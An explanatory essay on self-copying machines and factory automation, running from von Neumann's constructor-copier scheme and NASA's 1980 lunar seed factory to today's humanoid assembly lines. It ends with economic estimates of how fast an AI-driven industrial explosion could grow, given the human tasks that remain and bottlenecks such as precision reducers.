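In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann found a way out, which was to use the description twice. His machine has a constructor (A) that builds whatever a set of instructions describes, a copier (B) that duplicates instructions without interpreting them, and a controller (C) that runs the other two in the right order. If φ(X) stands for the instructions for building X, the constructor does this:

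A + φ(X) → X

Now give the machine the instructions for A, B and C together. The constructor builds a new A + B + C. The copier duplicates the instructions, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. The result is

A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

which is the whole of the original. The instructions never have to describe themselves, because the copier duplicates them as they are. Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they both read and copy, though von Neumann described the scheme several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

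*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the physical machine that von Neumann imagined. It moves around in a "sea" of spare parts, picks one up, checks whether its instruction tape calls for that part, and throws it back if not. When the duplicate is complete, the machine copies the tape into it and switches it on. Von Neumann only sketched this version. His rigorous proof was for an abstract machine on a grid of cells, each in one of 29 possible states.

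The more complex the parts in the sea, the less impressive such a machine is. Von Neumann pointed out that sufficiently complex parts make the problem trivial, and the NASA team gave the example of a robot that "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another finished robot. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a real laboratory robot that was not far from this. It assembled a copy of itself from four ready-made parts in 135 seconds, and the copy then started on the next one. People had made the parts, much as they made the bars for Columbia's Truss Links, and had put them in known places.

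### A factory for the Moon

The NASA study lasted ten weeks. According to Freitas (1981), *Report On The NASA/ASEE 1980 Summer Study On Advanced Automation*, 18 educators worked on it with 15 NASA engineers. One of their teams designed a 100-tonne "seed" factory, very roughly the mass that four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon. Over its first year, the seed would unpack itself into a disc 120 metres across.

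Mining robots, similar to front loaders, would dig a ring-shaped pit around the disc and bring the soil to a chemical plant, which would separate the minerals and extract metals with acid. Other machines would cast parts from iron, aluminium and molten rock, and lasers would trim the parts that had to be precise. Assembly robots would fit the parts together, and mobile robots would carry the finished machines to the edge of the disc or use them for repairs. Paving robots would extend the floor by melting soil with focused sunlight, and a roof of solar cells would power everything.

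| Part of the seed | Estimated mass in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Chemical processing | 15 to 76 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Making parts | 0.1 to 20 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6 to 7 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63 to 146 |

Freitas and Gilbreath call these numbers crude, and the range for making parts shows why. The replication time is even less certain, because the team picked one year as a trial value and then estimated what a seed would need to replicate that fast. This was a year of working time, which took two calendar years in the team's growth table, presumably because any place on the Moon is dark about half the time.

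If each factory builds one copy per working year, after a first year of setting up, the number of factories after T working years is

N = 2^(T − 1)

or 512 after ten. If all the factories work together on one copy at a time, each copy can start helping sooner, and the number grows about 2.7-fold per working year instead of doubling. Ten working years then produce more than 12,000 factories. Eighteen produce about 37 million, with an output of 3.7 billion tonnes a year, which the team compared to that of all human industry. On the calendar that is 36 years.

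The team wanted to start on Earth with a much easier task. A robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to build another to show that it had inherited the ability. The robot would then assemble other products too. After that, it would get only metal bars and sheets, so it would have to make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts. In the last stage, it would get only soil and ore. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's *Self-replicating systems* laid out a 20-year programme of development and demonstration.

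### What closure requires

The team used the word "closure" for a factory's ability to supply everything it needs to replicate itself, and distinguished closure in information, energy and matter.

Closure in information means that the factory can control all the work without outside help. The team estimated that a complete description of the seed would take 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes), which now fits on a cheap memory card. Software that could run the factory was a distant hope in 1980, and the team considered having people on Earth steer the robots instead. Today's AI models make planning and scheduling look much more manageable, but the policies that control the robots' hands are still a weak point.

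The factory's energy supply is less certain than the design suggests. The team estimated that the seed would need between 0.5 and 11.5 megawatts. A disc 120 metres across, the size of the factory, receives about 15 megawatts of sunlight when the Sun is directly overhead, so a roof of solar cells with 15 per cent efficiency would supply about 2.3 megawatts. That is enough for the lower estimates, but the highest would require a roof with five times the factory's area.

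Matter is the hardest. Whenever the factory cannot make a part, its designers have to add a machine that can, and that machine contains parts of its own. Suppose that each kind of part requires, on average, m further kinds that the factory could not already make. A factory that starts with P kinds of part ends up with

P × (1 + m + m² + …) = P / (1 − m)

as long as m is below 1. If m is 0.5, the list doubles. If m is 0.9, it becomes ten times as long, and if m is 1 or more, it never ends. Freitas and Zachary (1981) argue that the list must be finite, because the world's existing machines, with people operating them, already make all the world's machines. This is a good argument that closure is possible, but it says nothing about closure in 100 tonnes. Freitas and Zachary accept that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

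The factory also needs the right chemical elements. For each element, they calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process for every kilogram of product:

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the product, I its share of the soil, and E the share that the plant manages to extract, which they set at 0.93. Moon soil in the dark plains is 13.2 per cent iron, so a factory that was 30 per cent iron would need only 2.4 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. But the soil contains just 14.4 parts per million of copper. If 1 per cent of the factory were copper, it would need about 750 kilograms.

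A few scarce elements account for most of the soil the factory would have to process. Freitas and Zachary found that 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would provide over 90 per cent of the material for any of the three product mixes they considered. Providing all of it would take 45 kilograms for their own 18-element design and 2,984 kilograms for an 84-element mix based on American industry. They concluded that designers should either avoid scarce elements, for example by making wires from aluminium, or import the last 5 to 10 per cent of the material.

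### The last few per cent

The team called such imports "vitamin parts" and gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. It cited earlier studies in which space factories could supply 90 to 96 per cent of what they needed, although those factories made other products rather than copies of themselves.

If a factory makes a share c of each copy's mass, every tonne of imports supports

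1 / (1 − c)

tonnes of new factory. At 96 per cent closure that is 1 / 0.04 = 25 tonnes.

| Closure | New factory per tonne imported | Imports for one 100-tonne copy | Imports for 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 50,000 tonnes |
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| 96% | 25 tonnes | 4 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |
| 99% | 100 tonnes | 1 tonne | 1,000 tonnes |
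| 99.9% | 1,000 tonnes | 0.1 tonnes | 100 tonnes |

Ninety-six per cent would be excellent for a space agency paying for rockets, but growth would still depend on deliveries of the other 4 per cent. Suppose that one rocket a year brings 4 tonnes of vitamin parts. The factories can then build only one copy a year between them, however many there are, so growth is linear instead of exponential. After ten years there are 11 factories, whereas annual doubling would have produced 1,024. If a tenth of the imported parts wear out each year, ten factories use up the whole delivery as spares and growth stops. If the rockets stop coming, replication ends at once and the existing factories slowly fail.

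Measuring closure by mass also hides most of the difficulty. The central computer is 2.2 of the seed's 100 tonnes, so a factory could be almost 98 per cent closed and still unable to make a computer. The team allowed 3 tonnes for the equipment for making electronics. One of ASML's newest lithography machines weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the whole seed, and a chip plant needs many other kinds of machine. The chips of 1980 were far simpler, and simple chips might still be good enough to control a motor, but they could not run the AI models that would now be the obvious choice to manage the factory.

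Bearings and instruments are hard to make for a related reason. The balls in a good bearing are round to within a fraction of a micrometre, and the machine that grinds them needs very good bearings itself. The factory also needs an instrument more precise than the balls to check them. Each of these parts requires other difficult parts, so m is probably much closer to 1 for the last few per cent than for girders and paving slabs.

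The same formula applies to labour. If robots did 96 per cent of the hours needed to build and run a factory, each hour of human work would support 25 hours of work in total. That would transform an economy, but the economy would still stop without people.

### Printers that print printers

The most widespread machine that makes some of its own parts is a cheap 3D printer that prints in plastic. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project in 2005 to design one that could print as much of itself as possible. In 2008 a RepRap printed the plastic parts for a working copy, which soon began printing parts for another.

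The early RepRaps could print about half of their own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. People had to buy the motors, electronics, metal rods, heating element and plastic. They also had to remove each finished part, assemble the copy and adjust it until it printed well. Bowyer intended this division of labour and compared it to the relationship between flowers and insects, because people help the printer reproduce in return for the things it makes.

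This helped RepRaps spread to hobbyists all over the world, and the Czech company Prusa Research has used several hundred printers at a time to make plastic parts for the printers it sells. But the motors and chips still come from ordinary factories. The plastic parts were a sensible place to start because they were easy to print, but printing more of them does little to help make the other parts.

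### Factories that run unattended

The Japanese robot maker FANUC came closer to the NASA team's idea with a factory it was building at the same time. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the company announced a plant near Lake Yamanaka in which robots would make robots "virtually without human intervention". It expected to produce $70 million of robots and other equipment in the first year with 100 supervisors. It hoped to reach $300 million within five years with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual number.

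Press reports from the early 2000s described a FANUC plant that made about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. If both figures held, it could make about 1,500 robots before anyone had to come in. The plant did not need humanoid robots or modern AI to do this.

FANUC's plant could run unattended for a month because the company made a limited range of products in a building designed around the machines. People still designed the robots, programmed the plant, stocked it with materials and repaired what broke, so the unattended month was a very long interval between interventions. The plant's staffing figures also exclude the people who worked for FANUC's suppliers.

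Other early projects made similar trade-offs. A parts factory at the American company Ingersoll-Rand needed three operators and a supervisor per shift, where manual production would have taken about 30 operators. A Japanese government study in the 1970s aimed for a plant with 10 workers instead of 750, and listed self-reproduction among its goals. Neither plan covered the supply chain outside the factory.

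### Humanoids on the humanoid line

Several companies that make humanoid robots want those robots to help build more humanoids. Figure announced in 2025 that it would do this in its own factory, and Apptronik planned to do it with the manufacturer Jabil. UBTECH has publicly gone furthest, opening a plant in Liuzhou, southern China, on 12 September 2026 under the slogan "robots making robots".

Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots* (2026) reports that UBTECH's Cruzr robots unstack, load and carry materials at the plant, alongside human staff. According to *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026), the plant uses other equipment for final assembly, including fixed robot arms, devices that help lift heavy parts, and benches that rotate to give access to the half-built robot from every side. Sözcü's *İnsansı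 robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* adds that special machines and human workers still do much of the precise assembly. UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its own robots do.

The line is designed to make one robot every ten minutes and has a planned capacity of more than 10,000 a year. At that speed, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or 208 eight-hour shifts. A line that did not need people could run around the clock and make more than 50,000 a year, so UBTECH seems to have planned for something like a normal human working day. The company may also not need more capacity, since it sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026.

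Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người* reports that each humanoid has more than 2,000 screws, in many sizes, and that robot arms help workers tighten them. At one robot every ten minutes, the line has to drive over 200 screws a minute. Conventional robots already drive screws well when a feeder presents them in the right position. Flexible cables are much harder for robots to handle because they have no fixed shape.

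*Automated humanoids production line in place* (Qiu, 2026) reports that another Chinese line, in Foshan, opened in March 2026 and makes a humanoid every 30 minutes. Its promoters call it fully automated, but the technology blog Xpert.Digital reports that people wire delicate electronics, adjust the workstations and clamp finished robots into the test equipment. If that is right, the line's own robots mostly move things between human workers.

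UBTECH's robots may take on more of the assembly as they improve. The company wants its Walker robots to reach 80 per cent of human productivity by 2027, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. But staff at a robot training centre in Liuzhou told Reuters in August 2026 that robots sorted boxes and packed products at about 20 per cent of human speed, Vedomosti reports.

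### Final assembly is the easy part to close

All of these lines use components made elsewhere. In Rzeczpospolita's *Roboty tworzą roboty. W Chinach ruszyła pierwsza taka fabryka na świecie*, UBTECH's vice-president Pang Jianxin credits China's success in robotics to local suppliers that mass-produce gears, actuators and sensors. UBTECH also relies on other companies for bearings, batteries and chips, two of which are among the NASA team's three examples of vitamin parts.

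Suppose final assembly takes a tenth of all the human labour that goes into a humanoid, including the labour in component factories and mines. If robots did all of the final assembly but no other work, each hour of human work would produce only what 1.1 hours would without robots. If they also did 90 per cent of the remaining work, it would produce what 11 hours would. A maker's own assembly line is the most visible place to use robots, but most of the labour is probably elsewhere. That would hold even if assembly's share were half or twice as large, which it easily could be.

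Robots that build robots should also make robots cheaper, which would increase demand and pay for further automation. Freitas and Zachary expected this loop to cut prices dramatically. Prices have fallen that way, but so far mostly for other reasons. The Hindustan Times reports that the average cost of Unitree's humanoids fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, before humanoids were doing much factory work.

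### Will robots assemble their siblings by 2028?

Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics company Pantograph, predicted in December 2026 that within two years a robot would be able to assemble copies of itself. He argues that AI models can already plan complex work, so once a robot can reliably perform a series of dexterous movements, it will be able to combine them into a long job.

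The planning half of this is convincing. According to the Hindustan Times, OpenAI's Astra was not designed to control robots, yet it taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and given video from the robot's point of view. Most of the remaining doubt is about reliability. If a robot drove 2,000 screws per humanoid with the 99.99 per cent success rate that AGIBOT reported for loading tablets, it would get every screw right in about 82 per cent of the humanoids it built. At 98 per cent, a more typical rate, it would make an average of 40 mistakes per humanoid and would have to find and correct nearly all of them.

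Pantograph can make the task easier, because it designs its own robots and wants them to be cheap and durable. A robot with 50 large parts that snap together would be a far better candidate than a Walker. Cheng and colleagues have already used a simple arm to assemble the joints of such a modular design, and Almond's robot can finish spacers that go into its own body.

For now, people build Pantograph's robots. The company's undated advertisement for an assembly technician lists soldering, wiring, work with hand tools and inspection of finished robots among the duties. Fast AI Jobs' *Mechanical Design Engineer* gives the company's size as one to ten people and says it released its first model in July 2026. This is weak evidence against the prediction, since companies that automate a job start with people doing it.

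The prediction will probably come true in a narrow sense. Within two years, some robot is likely to assemble a working copy of itself from finished modules laid out in front of it, perhaps slowly and after several failed attempts. Completing the first stage of the NASA team's plan would also require that copy to assemble a copy of its own. Robots are much less likely to be assembling ordinary humanoids by then at full production speed and without human correction. Neither task would require the robots to make motors or chips.

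### Samsung's plan for 2030

According to Vedomosti's account of a Bloomberg report, Samsung has a much larger plan to automate its factories around the world fully or almost fully by 2030. Humanoids would work on the assembly lines and AI agents would replace the foremen. Головне в Україні's *Samsung готується представити свого першого людиноподібного робота* gives a more cautious account of the same report, in which Samsung makes its factories autonomous by 2030 and introduces humanoids gradually.

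Samsung (2026) announced in February that all its manufacturing would move to "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. It described AI agents for quality control, production and logistics, and said it was gradually introducing humanoids and specialised robots. It did not promise factories without workers, and part of the announcement was about making workplaces safer. A factory where software schedules the work and people do much of it could meet this goal.

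The timetable for full automation would be very tight. Samsung's board saw a prototype of its first humanoid in late November 2026, and the company plans to show it to the public in January, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung to debut its 1st humanoid robot at CES 2027* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Late to the race* (2026) reports that Samsung wants to automate more than 100 of its factories before it sells robots for the home. In the same article, the analyst Yang Seung-yoon expects serious testing of humanoids on production lines to begin in 2027. That would leave about three years to go from serious testing to automating more than 100 factories.

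Hyundai opened a new, highly automated car plant in Singapore in November 2023, where robots do about half of all tasks, Vedomosti reports. Robots have improved a lot since Hyundai designed that plant, but Samsung would also have to convert old factories that it built for people. It seems plausible that Samsung will almost fully automate some production lines by 2030, but it would be very surprising if it did so across the whole company.

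Samsung has an advantage over UBTECH because it makes many of its own components, including memory chips. Automating its chip plants almost completely, including maintenance, would do more for closure than any number of robots that assemble robots. Samsung would still have to buy its most advanced lithography machines from ASML, which needs thousands of suppliers to build them.

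## How much of an automated economy's work needs hands?

NASA's team started from the machines a self-copying factory would contain, while Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, started from the jobs people do now. In 2026 he wrote a series of essays on what he calls the AI industrial explosion, and he discussed it in an interview with Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. In the fifth essay, he asks which tasks an economy would still need if it only built more of itself, and how many of them need a body.

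Binder assumes an AI that can do any job a person could do remotely, at a competitive cost. Today's AI systems can't do this, but the assumption separates the physical problem from the question of how clever AI will become.

### From industries to tasks

The count begins with input-output tables, the US government's record of what each industry buys from every other. They show, for example, how much aluminium aircraft makers use and how much electricity goes into making the aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, as Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. In 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points.

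Binder replaces the human labour in the 2017 tables with the robots and computer chips that would do the same work. He then looks for the mix of industries that grows fastest if all output goes back into production. For an economy with only one industry, the growth rate would be

g = (1 − a − d) / b

where a is the share of output that production uses up as inputs, d is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and b is the value of the buildings and equipment behind each dollar of yearly output. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.08 and 0.7, g is 0.6 a year, and the economy doubles in about 14 months. Binder solves the same balance for some 400 industries at once and also finds a doubling time of roughly a year. Allowing for the time it takes to build factories, it is still well under two years.

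The fastest-growing economy consists mostly of construction, machinery, metals, electrical equipment and computers. Consumer goods and most services disappear, so robots don't have to be able to replace waiters, teachers or doctors.

Binder broke industries down into tasks using O\*NET, a US government database of what workers in each occupation do. He took the occupations this economy would need, weighted each activity by the number of people who perform it, and sorted the activities by what it would take to automate them. The table divides the manual work using his breakdown by occupation.

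| Kind of task | Share of all tasks | What would replace the person |
|---|---|---|
| Not needed, or possible remotely | about 53% | nothing, or software |
| Operating machines such as cars and cranes | 6% | sensors on the machine and an AI at the controls |
| Inspecting and measuring | 8% | fixed sensors, drones or four-legged robots |
| Manual work in factories | about 16% | robot arms and mobile robots |
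| Manual work in the field | about 11% | construction and mining robots |
| Manual installation, maintenance and repair | about 6% | roughly humanoid robots |

Most of the remote work is routine data collection, paperwork and coordination. Computers already do some of the machine operators' work. Driverless lorries carry ore in many mines, and Waymo runs taxis in more than ten US cities.

Movement and dexterity account for only a third of the tasks, less than one might expect in an economy of heavy industry. Installation and repair is the smallest group of manual tasks, but all the others depend on it.

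### The tasks that should resist longest

Binder thinks factory work will be the easiest manual work to automate, because engineers can design the building to suit the machines. Engineers now have to program each movement of an ordinary robot arm in advance, which often costs several times as much as the arm. An AI could work out the movements itself and deal with exceptions, so a process that fails one time in a thousand would no longer need a person standing by.

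Companies can already buy machines that do the skilled part of many fiddly factory jobs. Automatic screwdrivers detect a crooked screw from the turning force, and ultrasonic welders join wires. A person usually still has to position the parts, but that takes much less dexterity than doing the job by hand.

Much construction work is coarse, though it looks harder to automate because the site changes every day. Excavators, concrete pumps and cranes already supply the force. People lay and join buried pipes, tie steel reinforcing bars, and catch and bolt the beams that a crane lowers. Binder sees no reason why a machine could not do these jobs, though few companies have had a reason to build one without an AI to control it.

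He is least sure about two kinds of work, the first of which is routing flexible cable. People still assemble most wire harnesses, the branching bundles of cable inside cars and machines. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape the wires, but none can lay out a whole harness, because a cable has no fixed shape and almost every harness is different. This matters for robots that build robots, because wiring is reportedly one of the jobs that people still do on the humanoid line in Foshan.

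The other is working by feel where neither eyes nor cameras can see, for example on a connector behind a flange or a bolt deep inside a cabinet. Most grippers have hardly any sense of touch, so Binder expects automation to lag longest here. Pushing hard in an awkward position is less of a problem, because a robot could clamp itself to the structure. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as one standing free.

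Engineers can avoid much of this work. They can assemble whole power rooms in a factory before delivery, or replace a faulty module and repair it on a bench. Mascot's guided tools at JET served the same purpose. Binder expects some manual work to remain in old buildings for a while. If companies had to automate everything today, with a capable AI but current machines, he guesses that they could not automate a few per cent of the tasks.

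### How reliable is the count?

Binder's categories involve a lot of judgement. For example, someone inspecting a pump may first have to unscrew a cover. But such cases do not affect the overall result much. If half of the inspection and machine-operating tasks needed hands, the manual share would rise from 33 to 40 per cent.

A bigger problem is that weighting an activity by the number of people who perform it does not show how long they spend on it. A mechanic may spend five minutes on a form and three hours on a gearbox, yet each counts as one activity. If manual tasks take longer than paperwork, as seems likely in these trades, they account for more than a third of the working hours. The 6 per cent for installation and repair is also a share of tasks, and the share of labour could be larger.

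O\*NET also describes work as Americans organise it now. An automated economy would drop some tasks, such as fitting safety rails for human workers, and add others, such as replacing worn robot hands. Judging by the repair figures for humanoids, the added work could be considerable.

The evidence that robots can do the manual third is weaker than the percentages suggest. Binder says the rigorous approach would be to grade every task as demonstrated, plausible or truly hard, and that he has not done this. He argues instead that people with ordinary abilities do all of these tasks, so an equally intelligent AI with suitable bodies should manage them too. His evidence about the bodies comes largely from teleoperation.

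JET supports this argument better than the household chores in most robot videos, which involve little force. The argument works well for factory tasks, where robots such as those at Longcheer already do some of the work without an operator. For repair, teleoperation shows only that robots could probably do many of the tasks. It doesn't test wear, so how many robots would break doing them is unknown.

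### When one hard task is part of every job

The count treats tasks as if companies could automate them one by one, but the tasks in a real job depend on each other. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) modelled a job as a series of steps, each of which a person or an AI can do. If an AI does several steps in a row, somebody only has to check its work once, at the end. If a person has to do a step in the middle, that splits the series, and somebody has to check the AI's work twice. It can therefore be worth giving an AI a step that a person would do better.

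O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so Demirer and colleagues took the order from documented business processes for some occupations and had a language model infer it for the others. They then compared jobs with the same share of steps that AI could help with. In jobs where those steps were scattered, people used AI for fewer of them. The data are about software, not robots, but physical work should show the same pattern more strongly, because a person has to travel to each step the robot cannot do.

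Suppose that a repair visit consists of 20 tasks of three minutes each, with an hour's travel there and back. A hundred visits then take a technician 200 hours. Now suppose that robots are already on site and can do 97 per cent of the tasks. If the hard tasks are scattered at random, the share of visits that include at least one is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

The hard tasks themselves take only 3 hours, but a technician has to make 46 trips to do them, for a total of 49 hours. Human labour therefore falls to about a quarter of what it was. It would fall to 3 per cent if all the hard tasks occurred in the same three visits.

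Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that adding up the tasks AI could do overstates how many workers it would replace when the tasks depend on each other. The scattering of work that needs human help matters most for power lines, pipelines and telephone cables, which are among the hardest things to rebuild for robots.

### Growth with a human remainder

Suppose that companies solve this problem and people are left with exactly 3 per cent of the work, which is one reading of Binder's "few per cent". If every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, and freed workers can move to the remaining ones, the closure formula applies, and output per worker can rise by a factor of

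1 / 0.03 ≈ 33

before labour runs short. Binder makes this argument with one task in 20, which allows 20-fold growth. The table extends it to other remainders, for an economy with 100 million workers whose output doubles every year.

| Share of tasks left to people | People needed for today's output | Possible growth in output | Time until workers run short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million | 10-fold | 3.3 years |
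| 5% | 5 million | 20-fold | 4.3 years |
| 3% | 3 million | 33-fold | 5.1 years |
| 1% | 1 million | 100-fold | 6.6 years |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1,000-fold | 10 years |

This is convincing as an argument about growth. A few tasks that are hard to automate would not prevent an enormous boom, and companies would have several years to automate them before running out of workers.

If the people doing the last 3 per cent of the work stayed at home, output would eventually fall to zero, rather than to 97 per cent of its old level, because every product needs some of their work. Stocks of spare parts would delay the collapse for a time that depended on which tasks were left undone. An economy that could not route cable would stop building new machines but could keep using its old ones, whereas one that could not reach a failed connector in a power station might lose its electricity much sooner.

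If the share of work that needs people stayed the same, growth would also increase the number of people needed. At today's output 3 million would be enough, but after 33-fold growth the remaining tasks would occupy all 100 million. The economy would become independent of human labour only when that share reached zero.

Some economists doubt that growth would be so fast even with a small remainder. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat tasks as "weak links" that can replace each other only poorly. In a simple version with one task for machines and one for people, output is

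Y = 1 / (1/M + 1/H)

where M is the machines' output and H the people's. If both start at 1, Y is 0.5. Raising M to 100 raises Y only to 0.99, and no amount of further progress in machines can bring it above 1. Moving people into the human task raises H, which is why Binder's freed workers are so important to his argument.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 per cent of the productivity growth in American business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if companies had automated no more tasks after 1950. They project that yearly growth will reach only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if automation continues as in the past. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did, they project that growth will explode around 2060, but only once machines take over the last tasks holding back output.

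These results are compatible with Binder's, because Jones and Tonetti infer the pace of automation from history, while Binder assumes that almost all of it has already happened and asks what follows. If AI makes history a poor guide, as the past two years of progress suggest it might, Jones and Tonetti's dates are probably too late, but their reasoning about the last few tasks would still hold.

People might also keep doing some tasks because automating them isn't worthwhile. In the growth model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), people keep doing an essential physical task forever if automating it would take more computing power than the economy will ever have. Such a shortage seems unlikely, since Binder estimates that one eight-GPU server could do the thinking of more than a hundred workers.

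### How quickly could robots double?

A year before Binder's series, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar sketched the same process in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They expect it to happen in three stages.

The first stage is AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work while an AI instructs them step by step. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that the AI can watch and advise them, and the AI could also reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI could also double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these three effects gives about 10 times today's physical output. Doubling the manual workforce looks optimistic worldwide, since most countries have more manual workers than office workers.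 But even half the estimated gain would be huge, and it would require no progress in robotics, although AI would still depend entirely on people for physical work.

Robots then gradually take over the physical work until factories run without people and can build more factories. In the last stage, microscopic machines do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

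For the robot factories, Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways. The simpler one compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need

5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years

to produce as much as they already had. Better management by AI might make them two to four times as productive, which would shorten this to a year or less. The calculation is generous, because much of what American factories make is food, medicine and other goods that cannot be used to build a factory. It also leaves out the mines and power stations that supply them, whereas Binder's tables include these and still give a similar answer.

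The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive per hour as the average person would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would lengthen this to between one and two years, and free AI labour in design and management would shorten it again to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight. They put the doubling time at around a year in their main text, but at "a few years" at the end of their appendix.

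The second estimate depends heavily on how well the robots work and how long they last. Staff in Liuzhou reported robots working at a fifth of human speed. At that speed, a $100,000 robot working around the clock would do $24,000 worth of work a year and take more than four years to pay for itself. If it wore out sooner, it would not earn enough to buy a replacement. Even an ideal robot that earns its cost in five months would have to last longer than that for the number of robots to grow.

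Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double faster as robots become cheaper to make. They think it would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled, and that the doubling time could eventually fall to weeks or days. As evidence that this is possible, they cite rats, which can double in number in about six weeks, and fruit flies, which can do so in days. Animals show that physics allows such speeds, but they are a poor guide to robots built from motors and chips, because a rat grows all of its own parts from food.

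### How many robots the world makes

Robots would start from a very small base. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated robot production in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
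| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

If all 16,000 humanoids could match a person and worked around the clock, they would replace about 70,000 full-time workers. But customers bought most of them for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month doubling time because a tiny number is easy to double and because customers who want a robot to do useful work may behave differently.

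Humanoid sales have kept growing in 2026. AGIBOT shipped its 15,000th humanoid around the end of its factory broadcast in June, though that total covers several years. Larger machines still sell in much smaller numbers. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year.

To see how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became very useful, Denain and Rivière looked at past emergencies. American fighter production was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold during it. Synthetic rubber production went from barely growing to growing 4.65-fold a year, although the industry took four years to build. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2.

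New factories take 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is no object, and usually more than two years in the West. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Some 40,000 people would be needed to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. That is very little labour compared with the more than 40 million full-time workers those robots could replace if each matched a person's output around the clock. However, these staffing figures exclude workers at the factories' suppliers.

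Most parts would not be a problem. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than a thousandth of them. The tightest supply is of reducers, the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the hips. Factories make about 3 million a year, so even if robot makers bought all of them, they could build only

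3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000

humanoids a year. Another type, the cycloidal reducer, sets the same limit. More dexterous hands would make the shortage worse, because each finger joint may need a small reducer of its own, and Denain and Rivière's parts list does not include such hands.

Repairs would compete with new robots for the same parts. If a fleet of a million humanoids wore out two planetary reducers each per year, repairs would use 2 million of the 3 million, leaving enough for fewer than 170,000 new robots. A short-lived robot therefore slows growth in two ways, because it needs replacing and because it uses up parts that could have gone into another robot.

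Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Chinese companies are already expanding. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion, and they don't count any help from the robots. Robot production grows faster in Binder's model, though not drastically, rising from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

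### Materials, money and laws

Binder argues that even if scarcer resources made mining much more expensive, an economy doubling every year would hardly slow, because mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output. Copper is a harder case than iron, because nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use and a second economy would need as much again from poorer ore. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, though the cables have to be thicker. Binder expects only oil to run short, after the economy has grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

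He also doubts that chips would hold growth back, because they make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs. This reply is weaker, because a small share of the value can still be indispensable, as with the last few per cent of a self-copying factory. Binder accepts that tables with broad industry categories could hide a bottleneck in chip production.

Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and machines. Extra factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. Robots would do that work, and Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. Growth would start more slowly, with electricity generation taking about four years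 to double and two more to double again.

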